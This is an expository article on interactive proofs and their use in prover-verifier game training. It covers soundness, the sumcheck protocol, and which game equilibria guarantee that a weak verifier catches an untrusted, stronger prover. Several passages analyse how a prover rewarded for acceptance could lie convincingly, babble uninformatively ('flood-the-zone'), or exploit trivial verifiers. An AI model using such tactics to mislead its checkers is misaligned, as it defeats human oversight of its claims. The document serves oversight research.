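# Interactive proofs as the foundation of prover-verifier game training

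## What is an interactive proof, and what do completeness and soundness promise?

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful but untrusted party, the prover, tries to convince a weaker, trusted party, the verifier, that a claim is true. Interactive proofs are studied in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they require. The main finding about them is that a weak verifier that asks questions and makes random choices can apparently check far more claims than one that only reads a finished proof, without having to trust the prover.

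Machine learning researchers took up the idea because a person, or a small and well-understood program, checking a large neural network is in much the same position as the verifier in an interactive proof. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned the interactive proof into a training method. In a prover-verifier game, one network (the verifier) is rewarded for giving correct verdicts, and a stronger network (the prover) is rewarded for getting the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. Training is meant to lead the pair to something close to a proof system. How much of the theory's guarantee could carry over to such training depends on what the guarantee covers.

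### The written proof

Complexity theory mostly deals with decision problems, which ask a yes-or-no question of each input, such as "is this number composite?" asked of every whole number. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) write a decision problem as a pair $(X, S)$, where $X$ is the set of all inputs and $S$ is the set of inputs whose correct answer is yes. In their running example, an input is a programming task and a piece of code, and $S$ contains the pairs in which the code does what the task asks. To make a claim here is to say that a particular input $x$ belongs to $S$.

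A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists use this as a working definition of "fast". For an input of length $n = 100$, $n^3$ steps is a million, while $2^n$ steps is about $10^{30}$, too many for any computer to finish in practice.

Ordinary written proofs correspond to the class NP. A decision problem is in NP if every input whose answer is yes has a short proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time, and no input whose answer is no has such a proof. Finding the proof may take any amount of work. For example, someone who claims that 8,633 is composite can write down 89 × 97, and the reader only has to multiply. Graphs give a second example. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges), and two graphs are isomorphic if rearranging the labels on one graph's vertices can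 make it identical to the other. As Saha and Kumar (2014) explain in *Lecture 22*, the proof that two graphs are isomorphic is a description of the rearrangement. The verifier applies it to one graph and checks that the result matches the other.

NP has a prover and a verifier, but the prover sends only one message, and there is no known way to prove many negative claims like this. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, by Babai, illustrates the problem with a fable. King Arthur wants to seat his 150 knights round a table so that nobody sits next to an enemy. If such a seating exists, the magician Merlin can show it to him, and Arthur can check it in minutes. If none exists, the obvious evidence is a list of every possible arrangement with a pair of neighboring enemies marked in each, which Arthur could not finish reading in the lifetime of the universe. Nobody knows a form of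 short written proof that covers all such cases, and the usual conjecture is that there is none.

### Adding coins and conversation

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) proposed a broader notion of proof. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff observed that NP captures proofs that can be "written down in a book". They wanted to capture those that can be "explained in class", where a listener can interrupt at a doubtful step and the lecturer has to answer. Writing a proof in a book is harder than explaining it in class because the author must answer every possible question in advance.

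In the formal model, two machines share the same input and take turns sending messages. The prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, but it has its own random bits, or coin tosses. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects.

Interaction adds nothing if the verifier chooses its questions by a fixed rule. The prover could then work out the whole exchange beforehand and send it as one long message, which the verifier would check like any other written proof. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson remark in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that interactive proofs with a deterministic verifier coincide with NP. The coins matter because they make the verifier's next question unpredictable.

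Randomness brings a chance of error, so the definition has to say how much error it tolerates and of which sort. In the form that Hammond and Adam-Day use, a prover $P$ and a verifier $V$ make up an interactive proof system for $S$ if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: if $x$ is in $S$, then $V$, talking with $P$, accepts with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_c$.
- Soundness: if $x$ is not in $S$, then for any prover $P^*$ whatever, $V$, talking with $P^*$, accepts with probability at most $\epsilon_s$.

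The completeness error $\epsilon_c$ is the greatest probability that the verifier rejects a true claim that the honest prover $P$ supports. The soundness error $\epsilon_s$ is the greatest probability that it accepts a false claim. Hammond and Adam-Day require $\epsilon_c + \epsilon_s < 1$, which means that the verifier accepts true claims, when the honest prover argues them, more often than it accepts false ones. This rules out a verifier that ignores every message and accepts with probability 0.7, because its completeness error of 0.3 and soundness error of 0.7 add up to 1.

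Textbooks often use constant error bounds. *Arthur-Merlin Proofs* (Bun, 2023), for example, requires the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. Goldwasser and colleagues instead required error probabilities that shrink faster than one over any power of the input's length. The choice doesn't change which problems have interactive proofs, because repeating the protocol turns the weaker requirement into the stronger one.

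### What each condition covers

Completeness guarantees only that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, not that the prover at hand will. If a prover answers every question with gibberish, the verifier will reject its true claims, but the proof system is still complete. Rejection is therefore weak evidence that a claim is false, since the prover may have argued a true claim badly. Showing reliably that a claim is false requires a second proof system for the opposite claim. Goldreich and colleagues point out that a proof system for a set does not automatically yield one for the inputs outside the set.

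Soundness, by contrast, has to hold against every prover, including provers with unlimited computing power, provers with full knowledge of the verifier's program, and provers designed solely to fool it. In the later journal version of their work, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) note that the verifier need not trust, or even know, the machine it is talking to, as long as it trusts the randomness of its own coins. Soundness therefore depends only on the verifier, and one could establish it before any prover exists. Hammond and Adam-Day go slightly further and describe validity, meaning completeness and soundness together, as a property of the verifier.

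An interactive proof is easy to confuse with a weaker notion that cryptographers call an "argument", in which soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. As Goldreich and colleagues explain, cheating is then infeasible but not impossible. The guarantee depends on an assumption about what the prover cannot compute. An interactive proof makes no such assumption, which is a large part of its appeal to anyone worried about a prover whose abilities are hard to measure.

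Both conditions must also hold for every input. (The original definitions exempt a finite number of short inputs, since a verifier can store the answers to those.) The probabilities in the definition are over the coin tosses in the protocol, not the inputs. This is the biggest difference from the figures people usually quote for machine learning systems, which average over inputs. Suppose a verifier judges 99% of inputs perfectly and always accepts a false claim on the remaining 1%. Its average error is 1%, but its soundness error is 1, the worst possible value, because on some inputs a prover can fool it every time. Someone hostile who chooses the inputs can pick only those.

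*Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), lecture slides from a course at MIT, uses the same contrast to motivate the subject. Testing a model on a sample of typical inputs measures how often it is right on average, but a user also needs to know whether to believe the answer to the question she has just asked. A sound verifier addresses this need, except for a small chance that its random choices lead it to accept a wrong answer.

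### Proving that two graphs differ

The standard example of an interactive proof concerns graph non-isomorphism, the claim that two graphs are different however their vertices are relabeled. Nobody has found a method of short written proof that works for all such pairs. You can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving a relabeling that turns one into the other, but proving that no such relabeling exists seems to require checking them all, and a graph with 150 vertices has 150! possible relabelings.

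Goldreich and colleagues found an interactive proof that takes two messages. Call the graphs $G_0$ and $G_1$. One round goes as follows.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and picks $G_0$ or $G_1$ accordingly.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the shuffled graph, $H$, to the prover.
3. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph from which it thinks $H$ came.
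4. The verifier accepts if the reply matches its coin, and otherwise rejects.

Suppose two graphs each have four vertices and three edges. The edges form a path in the first graph and a star in the second, with one vertex joined to the other three. The graphs are not isomorphic, because only the star has a vertex with three edges. The prover can therefore tell which graph $H$ came from by checking whether $H$ has such a vertex. Large graphs may be much harder to tell apart, but a prover with unlimited time can try every relabeling of the vertices. Since $H$ is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs, the prover always answers correctly, so the completeness error is zero.

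Now suppose that the claim is false, and both graphs are paths with different labels. The verifier shuffles one of them and sends the result, $H$. Exactly as many shuffles turn $G_0$ into $H$ as turn $G_1$ into $H$, because each shuffle of $G_1$ corresponds to the shuffle of $G_0$ that first relabels it to match $G_1$ and then applies the same rearrangement. So $H$ was equally likely to arise from heads and from tails. Since $H$ gives the prover no information about the coin, any reply is right with probability 1/2, however much computing power the prover has.

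This works like a blind tasting. Someone who can tell two wines apart should pass every time, but if both glasses come from the same bottle, no taster can do better than chance. The verifier only tosses a coin, shuffles some labels and compares two bits. It never decides for itself whether the graphs are isomorphic, and it may have no practical way to do so.

The example also shows why the verifier keeps its coin secret. If the prover could see the coin, it would repeat the result of each flip and pass every round even when its claim is false.

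### Making the error small

The verifier can reduce the soundness error of 1/2 by repeating the round with fresh coins and accepting only if the prover gets every answer right. Because each new coin is independent of what came before, a cheating prover passes $k$ rounds with probability $(1/2)^k$, which is about one in a million for 20 rounds and one in a trillion for 40. The rounds can also run in parallel. In the protocol of Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends all its shuffled graphs in one message, and the prover sends all its answers back in another. The number of shuffled graphs equals the number of edges in each original graph.

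For any pair of isomorphic graphs, however carefully chosen, and any prover, the chance that the prover convinces the verifier that the graphs are not isomorphic is about one in a million. This does not mean that the protocol fails on one pair of graphs in a million.

When the verifier can both reject true claims and accept false ones, it takes a majority vote over repeated runs, because requiring every run to accept would reject too many true claims. If it accepts true claims with probability 2/3 and false ones with probability 1/3, a majority vote over 101 independent runs is wrong about three times in ten thousand, and the error falls exponentially with more runs. More runs are needed when the two probabilities are closer together. The strict form of the definition, which Hammond and Adam-Day give in a footnote, therefore requires a gap between them that does not shrink too quickly as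 inputs get longer.

Repetition reduces the chance of error because the error bound of 1/3 or 1/2 holds for the given input in every run, over that run's new random coins. It would not help the verifier described earlier, which always accepts a false claim on 1% of inputs, because that verifier would make the same mistake on those inputs in every run.

Goldreich and colleagues report that one can redesign any interactive proof to have zero completeness error without losing any of the problems it can handle. Some soundness error, however, is necessary for problems outside NP, because a verifier that never accepts a false claim can check only claims that already have short written proofs.

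### From 1985 to IP = PSPACE

Two papers at the same 1985 conference independently introduced interactive proofs. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, working in cryptography, wanted to measure how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of its claim. Their first example, a question about remainders of square numbers, used the same method as the graph protocol, in which the verifier disguises a secret coin toss and asks the prover to recover it. László Babai defined Arthur–Merlin games, in which the prover, Merlin, sees all the coin tosses of the verifier, Arthur, as they happen. The graph protocol fails without secret coins, but Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser soon showed that any problem with a secret-coin proof also has a public-coin proof, using a different protocol that needs at most two more messages.

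For some years the power of interactive proofs looked modest. Graph non-isomorphism was an intriguing case, but Babai recalls thinking it plausible that interaction could not handle negative claims in general, such as the one in Arthur's seating problem. Lance Fortnow and Sipser had even proved that it could not in a hypothetical setting where all machines may consult a certain imaginary source of answers. This view changed in late 1989. On 27 November Noam Nisan announced by e-mail an interactive proof with several separated provers for a very hard counting problem. On 13 December Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan circulated one that needed only a single prover and covered the seating problem and much else. On 26 December Adi Shamir announced the final answer to how powerful interactive proofs are, which appeared in a journal as Shamir (1992), *IP = PSPACE*.

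IP is the class of all decision problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of all decision problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input, however long the computation takes. A typical problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. The number of possible lines of play may be astronomical, but the computer needs little memory because it can follow one line to the end, note the result, and reuse the same memory for the next. PSPACE contains all of NP, as well as the problems of deciding whether an NP problem has no solution. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

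One half of Shamir's equation, that every problem in IP is in PSPACE, is fairly easy to prove. An interactive proof is a game of limited length between a prover and a series of coin tosses. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course on complexity, outlines how a computer with polynomial memory can go through every possible message and toss, one line of play at a time, to calculate the best possible prover's acceptance probability. The claim is true if that probability is high and false if it is low. The other half, that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, was the surprise, and proving it requires an algebraic idea.

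Paradise tells students that the result covers any problem one "could dream of solving", which only mildly exaggerates what a verifier can check. But the honest prover in these protocols may need to carry out a full PSPACE computation, and completeness doesn't guarantee that a less powerful prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness still holds for weaker provers, because they are only less able to convince the verifier of a false one.

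### Best responses and equilibria

Applying these definitions to training requires describing the prover and the verifier as players who each adjust a strategy to earn a reward. This description uses three concepts from game theory.

Suppose Ana and Ben want to have lunch together but cannot agree where. Ana prefers the café and Ben prefers the noodle bar, but each would rather eat at the other's favourite than eat alone. The table shows how much each of them enjoys each outcome, with Ana's figure first.

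| | Ben goes to the café | Ben goes to the noodle bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the café | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana goes to the noodle bar | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A best response is a player's best strategy when the other player's strategy is fixed. If Ana is at the café, Ben's best response is to go there too, where he gets 1 instead of 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, so that each strategy is a best response to the other. Lunch for two at the café is a Nash equilibrium. So is lunch for two at the noodle bar. Ana would be happier if they both moved to the café, but if she goes there by herself she eats alone. The concept does not say which of the two outcomes will occur, and players can settle into the one that suits Ana less and have no reason to leave it. (There is a third equilibrium in which both choose at random, and often miss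 each other.)

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits first, and the follower sees the commitment and gives a best response. The leader anticipates that response when choosing. If Ana leads, she sends a message that she is sitting in the café, Ben joins her, and she gets 2. If Ben leads, they eat noodles. The possible meals and the players' tastes have not changed, but the order of moves now decides the outcome and favours whoever commits first.

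For neural networks, a strategy is a setting of the network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Each player tries to minimise a loss, where a low loss corresponds to a high reward. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the players' strategies and $L_1$ and $L_2$ their losses. In the notation of Anil and colleagues, a Nash equilibrium is a pair $(w_1^*, w_2^*)$ such that $w_1^*$ minimises $L_1(w_1, w_2^*)$ and $w_2^*$ minimises $L_2(w_1^*, w_2)$. In a Stackelberg equilibrium with player 1 as leader, $w_1^*$ minimises $L_1(w_1, w_2^*(w_1))$, where $w_2^*(w_1)$ is the follower's best response to $w_1$. Player 1 therefore accounts for how her opponent will react to her choice, instead of treating the opponent's strategy as fixed, as she does in the Nash case. If the follower has several equally good responses, we must specify which one the leader should expect. Anil and colleagues assume for simplicity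 that the best response is unique, while Hammond and Adam-Day have the leader prepare for the one that is worst for her.

### The order of moves inside soundness

A problem has a sound proof system if there is a verifier such that, for all provers, false claims almost always fail. The verifier is fixed first, so the provers can adapt to it.

Soundness requires a single verifier that no prover can fool. The requirement would be nearly empty if the order were reversed, so that for every prover there is some verifier it cannot fool. For example, a prover might happen to begin its arguments for true claims with "clearly" and its arguments for false claims with "obviously". A verifier designed for this prover could reach perfect accuracy by reading only the first word, without checking the claims. But if the prover began every argument with "clearly", the verifier would accept every claim, including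 the false ones.

The quantifiers in "there is a verifier such that for all provers" follow the order of play in a Stackelberg game led by the verifier. The verifier commits to a rule for accepting and rejecting, and the prover, whose reward is acceptance, then looks for the messages that work best against that rule. When the claim is false, the prover's best response is the most convincing lie available. The rule is sound if even that lie almost always fails, because no other prover can do better.

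## How can a weak verifier check a claim it could not compute?

The graph protocol works because shuffled copies of isomorphic graphs look alike, so no prover can recover the coin. Most hard problems lack such a convenient property. The strongest interactive proofs, including those behind IP = PSPACE, rely on a general method called the sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (1992). It lets a verifier check the total of a sum with far more terms than it could add up. The prover and verifier repeatedly replace a claim about one sum with a claim about a smaller sum, until only a single value remains, which the verifier can calculate itself.

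### Turning a formula into a polynomial

A logical formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not $a$" becomes $1 - a$, "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$. Applying these rules from the inside out turns any formula into a polynomial that equals 1 wherever the formula is true and 0 wherever it is false. For example, "$x$ or $y$, but not both" becomes $(x + y - xy)(1 - xy)$.

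The sum of the polynomial's values over all 0/1 inputs is the number of ways to make the formula true, which is two in this example. Arthur's claim that his knights cannot be seated peacefully becomes the claim that such a sum is zero. With 100 variables, the sum has $2^{100}$ terms, or about $10^{30}$.

Rewriting a formula as a polynomial helps because the polynomial also has values at inputs that mean nothing in logic, such as $x = 10$, $y = 5$. Suppose one formula is never true, and another is true for exactly one of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs. Comparing them on random true-or-false inputs would almost certainly never reveal a difference. But their polynomials differ at nearly every point when the variables can range over a large enough set of numbers. The one-variable case shows why. Two different straight lines cross at most once. More generally, two different polynomials of degree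 at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d$ and so has at most $d$ roots.

The protocol does all its arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. This leaves just $p$ numbers, from 0 to $p - 1$, so the verifier can pick one uniformly at random. The rule about agreement still holds. The prime has to be larger than any possible total, since otherwise a wrong total might leave the same remainder as the right one.

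### A false claim modulo 97

In this example, $p = 97$ and $g(x, y) = x + y + 2xy$. This polynomial keeps the numbers small, though it doesn't encode a formula. Its values at the four 0/1 inputs are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so the true total is 6.

To support this total, an honest prover adds up over $y$ only and leaves the other variable open. It sends

$$g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + (3X + 1) = 4X + 1.$$

The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 5, add up to 6. It then draws a random challenge, say 10, and calculates $4 \times 10 + 1 = 41$. The claim becomes $g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 41$, which sums two terms instead of four.

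Now suppose the prover claims a total of 7. It can't send $4X + 1$, because the verifier would see that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. It must send another line, such as $5X + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 6. This line passes the check, but it agrees with the true one only at $X = 0$. If the challenge is 10, the prover is committed to 51, but the true value is 41.

The prover faces the same problem in the second round. The true line is $g(10, Y) = 21Y + 10$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 41. To support 51, the prover needs a different line, such as $31Y + 10$. Suppose the verifier's next challenge is 5. The false line gives 165, which is 68 modulo 97. The verifier evaluates $g$ at the two challenges and gets $10 + 5 + 100 = 115$, which is 18 modulo 97. Since the two results differ, it rejects the claim.

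| | Prover claims 6 (true) | Prover claims 7 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| First message | $4X + 1$ | $5X + 1$ |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Its value at the challenge 10 | 41 | 51 |
| Second message | $21Y + 10$ | $31Y + 10$ |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 31 = 41 | 10 + 41 = 51 |
| Its value at the challenge 5 | 18 | 68 |
| Verifier's own value of $g(10, 5)$ | 18 | 18 |
| Verdict | accept | reject |

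A cheating prover avoids detection only if a challenge lands on the point where its false line crosses the true one. If the first challenge had been 0, for example, both lines would have given 1, and the prover could have answered truthfully from then on. Each of the two challenges has at most a 1/97 chance of landing on such a point, so the soundness error is at most 2/97, or about 2.1%.

The same reasoning applies to any polynomial with $m$ variables and degree at most $d$ in each. In each of the $m$ rounds, a false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than $d$ of the $p$ possible challenges, so the soundness error is at most $md/p$. The verifier can make this bound arbitrarily small by choosing a larger prime. With 100 variables, degree 300 and a prime near $2^{61}$, the bound is about one in 77 trillion, even though the verifier handles only 100 short polynomials.

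The soundness proof is simple enough for a computer to check in full. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) does this using the same two cases. Either the prover sends the true polynomial and fails the verifier's check, or it sends a false one and can succeed only if the verifier happens to pick a challenge that favors it.

### What the verifier relies on

Four features of the protocol defeat the false claim, and the example shows what would go wrong without each of them.

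The prover commits to its line before it sees the challenge. If it already knew that the challenge was 10, it would send $55X + 73$. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 201, which is 7 modulo 97, so the line passes the check. Its value at 10 is 623, which is 41 modulo 97, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from then on, and the verifier would accept a total of 7.

The prover also can't predict the challenge. This matters because it can make its false line cross the true one at any point except 49. If the verifier drew its challenges only from the numbers 0 to 9, the prover would make the lines cross at one of those ten points each time, and its chance of success over two rounds would rise from 2% to 19%. The verifier doesn't have to keep any secrets, though. It announces each challenge as soon as it draws it, whereas announcing the verifier's random choices in the graph protocol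 would break that protocol.

The values of the true line add up to the true total, so a prover that defends any other total has to send a false polynomial. The limit on the degree ensures that this polynomial is wrong almost everywhere. Without that limit, the prover could send $4X + 2 - X^{96}$. By Fermat's little theorem, $X^{96}$ is 1 modulo 97 for every $X$ from 1 to 96, so this polynomial matches the true line at all of those points. At 0 it gives 2 instead of 1, which raises the total to the claimed 7. The false claim would therefore pass on 96 of the 97 possible challenges.

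The verifier can check the last claim alone. The earlier rounds only pass the falsehood from one claim to the next, without ever exposing it. According to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), the final check is the only time the verifier evaluates the original polynomial. If the verifier instead asked the prover for the value of $g(10, 5)$, the prover would answer 68 and the verifier would accept.

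### From counting to PSPACE

Lund and colleagues first used these ideas on the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. When every entry is 0 or 1, it can count the ways to pair off $N$ boys with $N$ girls, given which pairs are allowed. The permanent of a large table is a weighted sum of the permanents of smaller ones. The verifier asks the prover for the smaller permanents, checks that they give the claimed total, and then uses random challenges to merge the list of claims into one. If the claimed total is false, at least one claim on the list is false, and with high probability each merger involving a false claim produces another false claim. The process repeats until the table has only one entry. Its permanent is that entry, so the verifier can check the last claim directly. For a 10-by-10 table, the chance that a cheating prover succeeds is below one in 3,600.

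László Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, then found the versions described above, which count the ways to make a formula true. But counting isn't enough for PSPACE problems such as whether White can force a win in a board game. White can do so if White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has a further move, and so on. A formula for this must alternate the quantifiers "for some" and "for every".

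Shamir showed how to include quantifiers. In Katz's (2011) simplified version, from *Notes on Complexity Theory*, $P$ is the polynomial for the part of the formula after the quantifier. "For every $x$" becomes the product $P(0) \cdot P(1)$, and "for some $x$" becomes $1 - (1 - P(0))(1 - P(1))$. The whole expression equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The parties remove one quantifier per round, as in the sumcheck protocol, but the verifier checks one of these two expressions instead of a sum.

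On its own, this fails because each quantifier can double the degree. After 100 quantifiers, the polynomials could be too long for the verifier to read, and two different ones might agree almost everywhere. To keep the degree low, the parties can replace $P$ with the straight line through $P(0)$ and $P(1)$, which is $(1 - x)P(0) + xP(1)$. Because $x^k = x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1, this doesn't change the values at 0 and 1, which are the only ones that matter to the logic. Shamir kept the degree low with dummy variables, and Alexander Shen later introduced this replacement as a separate operation.

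Each replacement adds one round. The prover sends $P$, and the verifier calculates the line's value at the challenge it drew earlier for $x$, compares that value with the current claim, and draws a new challenge for $x$. For a statement with $n$ variables whose formula joins $m$ three-part conditions with "and", Katz calculates a soundness error of $(3mn + n^2)/p$. With 100 variables, 400 conditions and a prime near $2^{61}$, the protocol takes 5,150 rounds and has a soundness error below one in ten trillion.

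### Honest provers that can exist

The verifier in these protocols needs little computation, but the honest prover can need a great deal. For a formula with 100 variables, the prover may have to add up $2^{99}$ values to write its first message, so a real computer could not prove many of the true claims that completeness covers.

Using the same protocols on easier problems does not solve this, because the honest prover still takes more than polynomial time, as Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) explain in *Delegating Computation*, the full version of a 2008 paper. Their protocol is "doubly efficient", a term that Goldreich (2018) defines in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier runs in almost linear time, which is not much longer than it takes to read the input. Soundness still has to hold against cheating provers with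 unlimited computing power. The paper calls its prover a "muggle", the Harry Potter novels' word for someone without magic, in contrast to Babai's prover, the magician Merlin.

In a doubly-efficient proof, both parties run in polynomial time. Such proofs therefore cover only problems the verifier could solve alone in polynomial time, by simulating the prover, but they can still save it a lot of time. Suppose someone claims that in a group of 1,000 people, no five all know one another. There are about eight trillion groups of five to examine, but only 499,500 pairs of people. Goldreich describes a proof for claims of this kind, developed with Guy Rothblum, that applies the sumcheck protocol directly. The prover's work grows roughly with the number of possible groups, and the verifier's with the size of the list of who knows whom. The conversation takes about 50 rounds.

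Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol covers a much wider range of computations. It treats a computation as a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. For each layer, a low-degree polynomial encodes the values of all the gates. The prover starts with a claim about the output. The sumcheck protocol reduces this to a claim about the next layer's polynomial at two points, and a further exchange reduces the two points to one. The parties repeat these steps down the layers until they reach a claim about the value of the input's polynomial at one point. The verifier has the input, so it can calculate that value itself, without computing the layers in between.

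The verifier's time grows with the number of layers but barely with the number of gates in each. The protocol therefore suits computations that can be split among many processors, but saves the verifier little time on long chains of sequential steps. The circuit also needs a short description, because the verifier has no time to read it gate by gate. Goldreich covers a later construction by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum that handles long computations too, provided they need little memory. When he wrote, it was still an open problem whether every polynomial-time computation that uses memory proportional to its input has a doubly-efficient proof.

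These proofs make completeness achievable in practice for a real machine, such as a neural network with a fixed amount of computation for each answer. A prover that can carry out a computation can also prove its result with at most polynomially more work. Research on AI debate has since adopted the same requirement under the name "doubly-efficient debate". However, the proof shows only that a specified computation gives a specified output. For example, an honest prover can show that a neural network wrote a particular program even if the program is faulty.

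## Which game equilibria guarantee that the verifier accepts only correct claims?

The sumcheck verifier follows a rule that people wrote down and proved sound in advance. In a prover-verifier game, the designers choose each player's reward and the order in which the players commit, and training has to find the verifier's rule. Any guarantee must therefore come from the game's equilibria. Ideally, these would be exactly the complete and sound proof systems. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of the game and concluded that only two have this property.

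### The losses and the goal

Each round starts with an input $x$ whose correct label $y$ is 1 for yes or 0 for no. The prover reads $x$ and sends a single message $z$. The verifier reads both and outputs $p_v(1 \mid x, z)$, the probability it gives to yes. The rest goes to no. The verifier minimises $L_v$ and the prover minimises $L_p$:

$$L_v = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)\right], \qquad L_p = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_v(1 \mid x, z)\right].$$

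Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and any randomness in the messages. With natural logarithms, a player's loss is about 0.01 if the verifier assigns 99% probability to the label in that player's formula, 0.69 at 50% and 4.61 at 1%. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The two loss formulas differ only in the label, which is the correct answer in the verifier's formula and always "yes" in the prover's. When the correct answer is "yes", the losses are equal and the players cooperate. Otherwise, whatever lowers one player's loss raises the other's. A network uses the gradient of its loss to change its weights. Anil and colleagues prefer the logarithm partly because, with the usual output layer, this gradient vanishes only once the verifier gives full probability to the label in the player's formula.

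Anil and colleagues then restate completeness and soundness in machine learning terms. Recall is the share of yes inputs that the verifier accepts, and precision is the share of its acceptances that are correct. Completeness means that some prover can help the verifier reach perfect recall, accepting every yes input. Soundness means that precision is perfect whatever the prover does, so the verifier never accepts a no input. Both figures have to be perfect because they are averages over inputs, and an average reaches 100% only if no input that occurs is an exception.

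### Eight orders of play

A player commits by fixing its weights. Either player can commit first, or both can commit at once, and the input can appear before, between or after these commitments. This gives two simultaneous games and six sequential ones. The table shows what Anil and colleagues concluded about each.

| Order of events | Is every complete and sound pair an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
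|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, input | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, input, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both players at once, input | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, input | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, input, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Input, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Input, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
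| Input, both players at once | no | no | trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the input is given before the verifier chooses its rule. Suppose the question is whether a number is composite. If the input is 91, the verifier can commit to the rule "always answer yes" and have zero loss. If the input is 97, "always answer no" also gives zero loss. The verifier needs no arithmetic to find these rules, because minimising the loss on a single labelled input selects the correct constant answer. Both rules ignore the prover's message, and neither is a proof system.

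The first "no" in these four rows seems too strong, because a complete and sound pair is still an equilibrium. The verifier already has zero loss on every input, and the prover can't change the verdict on a false claim, so neither player gains by changing strategy. But a worthless verifier does equally well, so reaching an equilibrium is no evidence of soundness.

Ordinary training mostly avoids this failure because the same weights have to handle many inputs. But a verifier that memorised the answers to its training problems would come close to it.

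### When the prover commits first

A small invented example illustrates the other cases. The question is "is $N$ composite?", and $N$ is 91 or 97 with equal probability. The correct answer is yes for 91, which is 7 × 13, and no for 97, which is prime. The prover sends a number that it claims is a divisor of $N$. The verifier can test whether this number is a divisor other than 1 and $N$, but it has no other way to tell 91 from 97. The verifier's confidence in "composite" must stay between 0.01 and 0.99, which keeps all the losses finite.

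An honest prover sends 7 for 91. 97 is prime, so for 97 it sends a useless number such as 2. An uninformative prover sends 2 for both numbers. The verifier can check whether the number it receives divides evenly, answering 0.99 if it does and 0.01 if it doesn't, or it can ignore the message and always answer 0.5. The table gives the average losses, with the prover's first.

| | Verifier checks the division | Verifier always answers 0.5 |
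|---|---|---|
| Prover sends 7 for 91 and 2 for 97 | 2.31, 0.01 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Prover sends 2 for both | 4.61, 2.31 | 0.69, 0.69 |

If the prover leads, it picks a row, and the verifier responds with the better column for itself. If the prover sends honest messages, the verifier checks them, and the prover's loss is almost zero on 91 but 4.61 on 97, an average of 2.31. If the prover sends 2 both times, the verifier learns nothing from the message and answers 0.5, so the prover's loss is only 0.69. The prover therefore prefers to babble, sending the same uninformative number each time. That number must divide neither 91 nor 97. Sending 7 both times would let the verifier distinguish the two cases, because 7 divides 91 but not 97.

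Babbling remains the best choice with any number of inputs. Once the prover has committed, the verifier minimises its loss by matching the odds. If 30% of the cases that look alike to it have the answer yes, it gives yes a probability of 30%. Its average confidence in yes then equals the overall share of yes inputs, $q$, whatever the prover does. The prover influences only how much that confidence, $c$, varies from input to input. The graph of $-\log$ curves upward, so variation costs the prover:

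$$\mathbb{E}[-\log c] \;\geq\; -\log \mathbb{E}[c] = -\log q.$$

The prover reaches this minimum if $c$ is the same for every input, which means giving the verifier no information about the answer.

The result depends on the shape of the loss. If the prover's loss were instead one minus the verifier's confidence, honest messages and babbling would both give it a loss of 0.5 in the example, and it would have no reason to prefer either.

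Anil and colleagues use an even smaller case in their proof. The input is a single bit, and the prover can either reveal it or send the same blank symbol whether the bit is 0 or 1. Without a cap on confidence, the prover's loss is infinite if it reveals the bit and 1, in base-2 logarithms, if it sends the blank. They call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic of producing so much noise that people can't tell what is true. They use it to prove their Theorem 1, that reaching an equilibrium of a prover-led game is neither necessary nor sufficient for having found a complete and sound protocol.

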